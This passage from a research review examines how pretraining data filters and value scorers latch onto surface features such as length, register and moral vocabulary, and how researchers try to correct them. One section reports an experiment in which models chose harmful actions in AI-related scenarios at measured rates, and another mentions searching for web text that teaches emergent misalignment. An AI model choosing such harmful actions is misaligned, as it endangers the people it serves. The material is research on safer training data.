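| Top half | 0.32 | 63% |
| Top tenth | 0.70 | 77% |
| Top hundredth | 1.07 | 88% |

The change is largest at the extremes. If the feature is the rate of moral words, the tenth of the corpus with the highest rate supplies about 27% of the pages that pass a threshold that keeps the top-scoring tenth, while the tenth with the lowest rate supplies less than 2%.

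A skewed corpus doesn't prove that the scorer uses a shortcut, since a perfect scorer's scores could show the same correlation with style. A shortcut can also skew a corpus's style while doing little damage to its substance. Suppose a score gives a weight of 0.6 to substance and 0.4 to an unrelated surface feature, all in standard deviations, and the rest is noise. The top-scoring tenth of pages would then average 1.05 standard deviations above the mean in substance, compared with 1.15 without the shortcut. A developer who checked only whether the kept pages had better values would find that the filter worked almost as well as it could, and might never notice that the prose had changed.

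### A quality filter that learned length

Some pretraining filters score documents without a language model. The developer collects a set of good documents, trains a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that look most like the good set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) studied filters of this type and found one that had learned to use document length.

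If the classifier is as accurate as possible, its score for a document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good set and on the web. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. Any property that is more common in one set than in the other will improve the classifier's accuracy. In this case the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and its documents were shorter than typical pages in the web corpus. The classifier gave short pages higher scores. A classifier trained with a different good set, KnowledgePile, had no such preference.

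The researchers retrained the classifier on examples with more similar lengths, but the paper gives two accounts of how they did it. According to the main text, they kept only OpenOrca documents above a minimum length, 500 in one version and 700 in another. According to a figure caption, the bias remained after they changed the OpenOrca examples and disappeared only when they sampled shorter web pages for the other class. If the caption is right, matching lengths works only if it closes the length gap between the classes. The researchers also trained models with 350 million parameters on the new selections and plotted the models' benchmark results, but they did not conclude whether the correction had helped. *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (2022) had earlier addressed the same problem in sentiment classifiers by dropping training examples whose lengths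 fell outside the range that both classes shared.

A value filter built from a set of exemplary texts would have the same weakness. If the texts were essays on ethics, a classifier could do well by recognising essays. Classifiers trained on a language model's labels are less prone to this, because high-scoring and low-scoring examples can come from the same sources. Maini and colleagues added toxic examples from 4chan and reader comments, which partly removes this advantage.

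The formula also means that a strict threshold can favor text that is rare on the web over text that is more common in the exemplary set. Suppose sermons make up 10% of the exemplary set but only 1% of the web, while practical advice makes up 40% of the set and 20% of the web. A sermon then scores $10/11 \approx 0.91$ and a page of advice $40/60 \approx 0.67$, so a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring texts gets mostly sermons. Nait Saada and colleagues observed something similar when they used KnowledgePile as the exemplary set. As they kept a smaller share of the web, the resulting models got better at predicting the KnowledgePile documents with the highest scores and much worse at predicting those with the lowest.

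Even so, stricter selection usually improved results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to removing bad text, so better benchmark results are poor evidence that a filter doesn't rely on shortcuts.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, changed style directly to test another widely used filter, the FineWeb-Edu classifier. They found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles would reverse about 7% of the classifier's decisions and let some low-quality text pass the threshold. Both filters grade quality rather than values, but the results show that surface features can decide which pages enter a real corpus.

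### What a change of register does to a model

If value scorers penalise informal language as the essay graders did, a filter would leave fewer forum threads and personal blogs in the corpus. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how such a change affects a model. They used an existing classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on single registers and on mixtures. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens and evaluated it on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

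Training on a random sample of the whole corpus gave better average results than training on any of the main registers alone. News did surprisingly badly. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinionated blogs and sermons, gave the fourth-best model. The best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, and beat both the unsorted corpus and FineWeb, a carefully filtered public corpus. Adding forum discussions and then transcribed speech lowered the average.

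A preference for neutral prose could therefore hurt a model if it replaced opinion with news, but help it if it removed forum threads. The second result is less certain because every register took an equal share of the mixture, so adding forum discussions also cut instructions and opinion from a fifth each to a sixth. Having less of those texts may explain the drop in performance.

The averages also combine strong and weak results. The model trained on instructions did very well on questions about physical tasks but was among the worst on general knowledge. Stories and blogs helped with questions about social situations, although no model improved by more than about 0.03 on that test during training. None of the nine tests measures values, and Myntti and colleagues selected registers directly rather than through a score. Their results show that register affects what a model can do, but not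 whether it affects how the model behaves.

### Who disappears from a filtered corpus

Filters can also change which people a corpus mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most pretraining corpora. They identified about 128,000 mentions of real people per sample and used Wikidata to group these people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

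The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed. The last column is calculated from their figures. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of mentions.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mostly matching sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
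| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women at up to three times the rate for men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically worsen the under-representation of women. The effect is consistent in direction but small across the whole corpus, because the filters remove so little. The two quality filters changed the balance more, and in women's favour.

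A small average loss can hide a large loss for particular people. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five. Part of the gender gap therefore comes from subject matter. Some of the removed sentences may deserve removal, but a list of sexual words can't distinguish a pornographic advert from a report on an actor's lawsuit.

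Sentences flagged by the word lists or toxicity classifiers passed the quality filters more often than other sentences did, so the filters could not replace a judgement of harm. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences, but at least 90% of the flagged ones. For the filter based on Reddit links, the figures were 55% and 69%. This was perhaps because many of the flagged sentences came from well-written articles. A value scorer that relied on polish could fail in the same way.

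### Selection by keywords alone

A keyword filter is the limiting case of surface-driven selection, because it scores documents only by whether certain words appear. *Alignment Pretraining* built one to remove writing about AI, in order to test whether such writing influences how a model behaves. The filter searches text for patterns called regular expressions.

Some terms were enough to exclude a document on their own, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer". A document was also excluded if it contained, anywhere in its text, both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from lists of negative or suspicious terms, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals".

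The researchers tuned the lists on 529 documents they had labelled themselves. They wanted to catch all 230 that showed AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They accepted many false alarms so that the filter would miss very little. They say the method is probably unsuitable for training a commercial model.

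Under these rules, a guide to electrical transformers fails immediately. So does a page on the anthropic principle in cosmology, because the filter ignores capital letters and Anthropic is on the list of AI companies. A report on a robot football match fails if it mentions goals. As with the moral dictionaries, long documents are especially likely to fail because they have more room for both halves of a combination.

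More seriously, the filter can't distinguish a threat from a warning, a limitation common to keyword methods. One document it removed describes a public meeting on the ethical use of AI by the US military. Another lists six kinds of AI that "ethical developers should avoid".

The filter still changed the resulting model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data, then asked them to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in scenarios about AI systems. On questions based on articles and podcasts, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. After the same further training as assistants, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models chose it 34% and 28% of the time, respectively.

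Crude selection can therefore work when the aim is to remove a topic. It doesn't show which of the removed documents mattered, because warnings, company news and stories about evil robots were all removed together. The effect was larger when the researchers left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. These made up about 1% of the data, and the initial rate fell from 45% to 9%. They described what an AI did and why, which counts as substance here, but their wording presumably also differed from that of ordinary web pages.

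### Whether moral words teach something themselves

Moral vocabulary may be more than a shortcut, because moral words may affect what a model learns from a document. If a model learns more from a page that calls an act cruel than from one that only describes the act, a scorer that rates the first page higher may be useful for training even if it measures values badly.

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested this idea with writing about animal welfare. They wrote 100 pairs of roughly 140-character passages for each of ten linguistic features. Only one passage in each pair had the feature. They then fine-tuned two small base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on the 100 passages with each feature and the 100 without it, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

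To test the results, they wrote 50 questions with two answers each. One answer favoured animal welfare and the other acknowledged the animals' suffering but put something else first. In an item from *Assert, don't describe* about caged hens, for example, the first answer calls cage-free eggs "the right ethical choice", while the second holds that the costs outweigh the ethical gains. The two answers share most of their welfare vocabulary, so a model can't choose between them just by recognising such words. The outcome is a preference score,

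$$\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{t=1}^{n_a} \log p(a_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{t=1}^{n_b} \log p(b_t),$$

where $a$ is the pro-welfare answer, $b$ is the alternative, and each token's probability depends on the question and the tokens before it.

The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on those without it.

| Feature | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
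|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severity of harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present rather than distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
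| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

In Llama, moral vocabulary made the pro-welfare answer about 19% more probable per token relative to the alternative. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene.

That conclusion requires passages that differ only in wording, but the moral-vocabulary pairs also differ in meaning. In the printed example, one passage states that there is a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts and that neglecting them is a form of cruelty. The other mentions a "protocol" for removing them because they block and contaminate the shaft. Only the first passage gives the animals' welfare as a reason to act, so the result can't separate the effect of moral words from the effect of a moral claim.

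An earlier version of the experiment failed for a related reason. Brazilek and Dunn had measured perplexity, or how poorly each fine-tuned model predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. But the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words about animal welfare, and when they built new pairs with nearly the same welfare words, the differences almost vanished. The models had become better at predicting those words, with no clear change in their views. The later test matches the vocabulary of the two answers, but the training passages still differ in vocabulary.

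The models may also have picked up a style of writing. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers tend to be more declarative and the alternatives more concessive. Training on firm statements could make the firm answer more probable, whatever it recommends. The certainty passages fit this explanation. In the printed pair, sensors have either "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped in a shaft or given a preliminary indication of it. Neither version takes a position on how anyone should treat the animal, though other pairs in that group may express more of an opinion. Yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama.

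The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of significant features suggests. The five seeds varied the training run but not the passages, so the tests don't show whether another 100 passages would give the same result. On Mistral, the effect of moral vocabulary was only just significant (p = 0.049) and would not remain so after correction for ten comparisons. Training on the passages without moral vocabulary still raised Mistral's score from 0.594 to 0.680, more than half of the rise to 0.753 that followed training on the moral versions.

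Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Most of the fine-tuned versions of Llama scored below its starting point, so for that model, many of the helpful features only made the drop smaller. Brazilek and Dunn do not claim that the effects would carry over from 100 short passages to pretraining on trillions of tokens.

The objection therefore has some support, but more for rewarding explicit moral claims than for rewarding moral words. A rubric can openly reward such claims as part of what a document endorses. The experiment gives no reason to reward the ornate account of Dana's cover-up, whose moral words make no claim about what she did. Finding out what a model learns from that kind of text would require fine-tuning on all four versions of such stories, then testing whether the model reports its own errors.

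## Attempts to make scores ignore surface features

A developer who finds a shortcut in a value scorer can try to remove it by changing the rubric, adjusting the finished scores, or changing how the small classifier that scores the full corpus is trained. Researchers have tested all these approaches, but mostly on model judges and reward models that grade answers to questions. Many of the remedies reduce the effect of a surface feature, but it is harder to choose how strong the correction should be, because too strong a correction makes the scorer prefer the opposite feature.

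### Telling the scorer to ignore style

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the rubric. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* when they searched for web documents that might teach a model harmful behaviour. They told a small Llama model that a page may be dark or provocative, and instructed it to "evaluate objectively regardless of tone or theme". The model then gives the page a quality score and a document value score, which measures how far the page promotes or normalises harmful conduct.

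The experiments test how the selected pages affect a model, not whether the instruction works, and other parts of the prompt may work against it. A fifth of the quality score depends on clean formatting, including whether the page reads like "intentional writing", so polish can still affect which pages get through. The prompt also includes sample texts with the scores they should get. A story about a man who makes his partner doubt her own memory gets 6 out of 10 for harmfulness, a survivor's account of a similar relationship gets 2, and a list of warning signs gets 0. The survivor's account and the list use the word "abuse" or "abusive" and the story doesn't, so a scorer could learn from these examples to give lower harmfulness scores to texts that contain the word.

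Jadhav and colleagues instructed their essay graders to ignore style, but the graders still penalised informal answers. The researchers conclude that instructions are not enough to prevent the bias. That is correct, but they didn't run the same test without the instructions, which may have reduced the penalty.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made that comparison. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and a Gemma 4 model) chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with 500 pairs for each type of bias. In one condition, the prompt described the bias and warned against it. In another, the judge gave its verdict, checked that verdict for signs of the bias, and then decided again. The table shows the three judges' average accuracy.

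| Misleading feature | No warning | Warning | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Positive framing | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Fake citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |

The warning did not reduce bias from length or formatting but greatly reduced bias from fake citations. The second pass reduced every bias, although most of the improvement on length came from Gemma, the weakest judge. In the citation tests, the judge's second-pass output often identified a source as invented but still labelled the first verdict unbiased. Soumik likewise found that the best remedy depends on the model.

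The second pass also works less well when nobody knows which bias to look for. Asking Claude to look for length bias raised its accuracy on the length test from 94.0% to 98.6%, while asking it to look for "any systematic bias" raised it only to 94.8%.

These tests can't detect over-correction. For formatting, confidence and citations, Yin and colleagues always put the attractive feature on the wrong answer and removed it from the right one. A judge that learned to reject any answer with a citation, real or fake, would get a perfect score on the citation test. The questions also had known answers, and Yin and colleagues caution that the results may not transfer to more subjective tasks.

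A second pass requires at least one extra call for each text. That would be expensive for a whole corpus, but a developer could run the second pass only on the much smaller sample used to train the classifier.

### Estimating the score at a fixed length

Another remedy leaves the scorer alone and adjusts its output. The developer regresses the scores on length and then subtracts the part that length predicts. For document $i$ with score $R_i$ and log length $L_i$,

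$$R_i = a + b L_i + e_i, \qquad R_i^{\text{adj}} = R_i - b\,(L_i - \bar{L}).$$

The adjusted score estimates what the document would have scored at average length. If $b$ is 0.4 points per doubling, the adjustment subtracts 0.8 points from the score of a page four times the average length. The calculation takes almost no compute, even for millions of pages.

The best-known use of this idea is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled version fits a regression to the verdicts to predict how often the chatbot would win if both sets of answers were equally long.

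Using regression to remove the effect of length also removes any real relationship between length and value. Suppose a scorer wrongly adds 0.1 points per doubling of length, but longer pages also deserve 0.3 points more per doubling because they are more complete. The regression estimates only the total, 0.4, and removes all of it. The corrected scores then underrate longer pages by 0.3 points per doubling, which is a larger error than the original 0.1.

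Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, raise this objection in a study of Compar:IA, a website run by the French government where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The preferences here are human, so the study is evidence about the correction rather than about model scorers. The researchers analysed about 137,000 votes with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes style:

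$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers on feature $f$, $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Sorting chatbots by $\beta$ alone gives a style-adjusted ranking.

Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 chatbots at least ten places in the ranking. One fell 48 places and another rose 43. But the new ranking didn't agree any better with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the 38 chatbots that also had a score on that index, the rank correlation was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that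 the adjustment made the ranking worse.

A regression can't separate the effects of features that occur together. The estimated increase in the odds of winning from bold text fell from 20% to 11% once the model included length and language. An extra standard deviation of length also raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers but by only 6% among longer ones. Web pages vary in length far more than chatbot answers do, so a single coefficient for length would probably correct some pages too much and others too little.

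Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A corpus developer must still either keep or reject each page, but could read the pages where the two versions of the score disagree.

### Using edited texts to find unreliable training examples

A developer can also act earlier, while training the scorer, as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did with reward models in *DynaCF*. The training data are pairs of answers, one that people chose and one that they rejected. Training widens the margin $m$, the reward for the chosen answer minus the reward for the rejected one.

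The method makes several edited versions of each chosen answer, with less formatting, for example, or a more neutral tone. If the margin changes a lot, the model was relying on the features that the edit removed. With $K$ edited versions and margins $m_k$, the sensitivity of a pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\, \frac{\text{number of } m_k \text{ below } 0}{K}.$$

The second term adds a penalty, with strength $\mu$, when an edit makes the model prefer the rejected answer. The pair's training weight is then $1 - s$, with a minimum of 0.1. If the original margin is 0.8 and two edits reduce it to 0.6 and 0.5, the average change is 0.25 and no penalty applies, so the pair gets a weight of 0.75, compared with 1 for a pair that the edits don't affect.

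Using simple rules instead of a language model to make the edits avoids some of the side effects of rewriting. An edited answer must keep at least 55% of the original's tokens, or 75% for code and 85% for maths. Maths edits must also keep every number. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight. These checks are weaker than having people compare the versions, because an edit that dropped the word "not" would pass.

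Liu and colleagues tested the result on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers and presents each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in "hard" ones. Random guessing would get 50% of the comparisons right.

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
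| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

Accuracy rose on the hard comparisons, where style favoured the wrong answer, and stayed the same on the easy ones, so there is no sign of over-correction. But most of the bias remains. The smaller model's accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from below chance to exactly chance, which is still 41 points lower than its accuracy on the easy ones.

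When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, below ordinary training. They think this is because the model has not yet developed its shortcuts, so the measurement penalises the wrong examples. The full method measures sensitivity again throughout training, which adds about 12 to 13% overhead.

A developer could adapt this to the small classifier in a value-scoring pipeline by editing each labelled page and checking how far the classifier's score moves. But giving an example less weight doesn't correct its label, so if the large model gave informal pages low scores because they were informal, the classifier would still learn from those scores.

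### Changing the weight of each training example

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, start from the behaviour they want and work back to the training data. They trained a Gemma 2 reward model on about 74,500 pairs of answers and found the usual bias on RM-Bench. They then estimated how each pair contributed to it by sampling many slightly altered copies of the model. If the copies that do better on a particular pair tend to do worse on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight would probably make hard accuracy worse. The estimate for pair $j$ is a covariance across the copies,

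$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the model's error on one group of benchmark comparisons, $\ell_j$ is its error on pair $j$, and $L$ is its average error on the training data. From these estimates they calculated the smallest changes in weight that should raise the error on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. About 5% of the pairs ended up with a negative weight, and for those the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained the model again.

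Over five runs, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the model's mistakes were less tied to style. Estimating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The same weights worked nearly as well or better on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, but much worse on a Llama model.

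The researchers also tried a much simpler correction based only on length, which gave a pair less weight the longer its chosen answer was relative to the rejected one. The table compares single runs of each version. RewardBench 2 is a general test of reward models.

| Training weights | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
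| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only correction scored highest of the three on hard comparisons, but it replaced the model's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate in all three columns, at roughly the 70% reached when the styles match. The original model was 46 points more accurate when the right answer was the more elaborate one than when it was the plainer one. After the length-only correction, this gap reversed to 26 points, and the model did slightly worse than guessing when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted. The drop of more than 9 points on RewardBench 2 suggests that the new bias also hurt the model elsewhere.

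The size of the weights explains the reversal. By the paper's formula, a pair's weight falls to zero when the chosen answer's length advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and to −1.5 at one standard deviation. Pairs in that range had their answers swapped, so the model learned to prefer the worse answer because it was shorter. Wang and colleagues left more extreme pairs at their normal weight. They matched the correction to the scale of their own method rather than tuning it, and say a gentler version might work.

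Even patterning over-corrected in one area. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. On the easy version of these questions, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. The researchers traced most of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting it to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the loss without reducing the gain on hard comparisons. On code questions, the bias towards elaborate answers hardly changed. A model can therefore be over-corrected on one kind of text and under-corrected on another, and the average across both will look reasonable.

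### Correcting a score without known answers

All these researchers could check their corrections against questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues found that moderate reweighting worked better on the benchmarks than weak or strong reweighting. Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Value scores have no such benchmark to show when a correction has gone too far.

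The obvious substitute, checking whether the surface feature still predicts the score, can be badly misleading. The first two columns of the table below give the original scores from the invented scorer that rated the four passages about Dana. Suppose half the pages in a corpus use moral vocabulary, and 80% of those pages are honest, compared with 20% of the plain ones. Pages with moral vocabulary then average 7.6 and plain pages 3.6, so a regression estimates the effect of moral vocabulary at 4 points, although its true average effect is 2.5.

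| | Plain | Moral vocabulary, original | Moral vocabulary, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Hides the error | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The correction turns an average bonus of 2.5 points for moral vocabulary into a penalty of 1.5. A developer would conclude that the shortcut was gone, because pages with and without moral vocabulary now both average 3.6 and the vocabulary no longer predicts the score. At a threshold of 6, the original scorer wrongly kept the ornate cover-ups, which make up 10% of the corpus, while the corrected scorer wrongly rejects every honest page that uses moral vocabulary, which is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 4 would fix this, but the developer couldn't tell that from the scores.

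Human ratings of substance would reduce the problem if the raters didn't share the shortcut. A small set of texts like the four about Dana, with style and conduct varied separately, would be more direct, and would test a value scorer the way RM-Bench tests a reward model. The developer could strengthen the correction until changes of style no longer raise or lower the scores, while checking that the scores of the honest and dishonest versions stay as far apart as before. The set would need examples from each major genre, since patterning overcorrected on one type of question and had almost no effect on another. As with any counterfactual rewrite, people would also have to confirm that the style edits didn't change the substance.

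This works for spelling, formatting and padding, which most people would agree should not affect a value score. Anger, hedging or a first-person voice can reveal what a writer endorses, so it may be right for them to affect the score. The developer would have to decide how much each should count before measuring whether the scorer overweights it.
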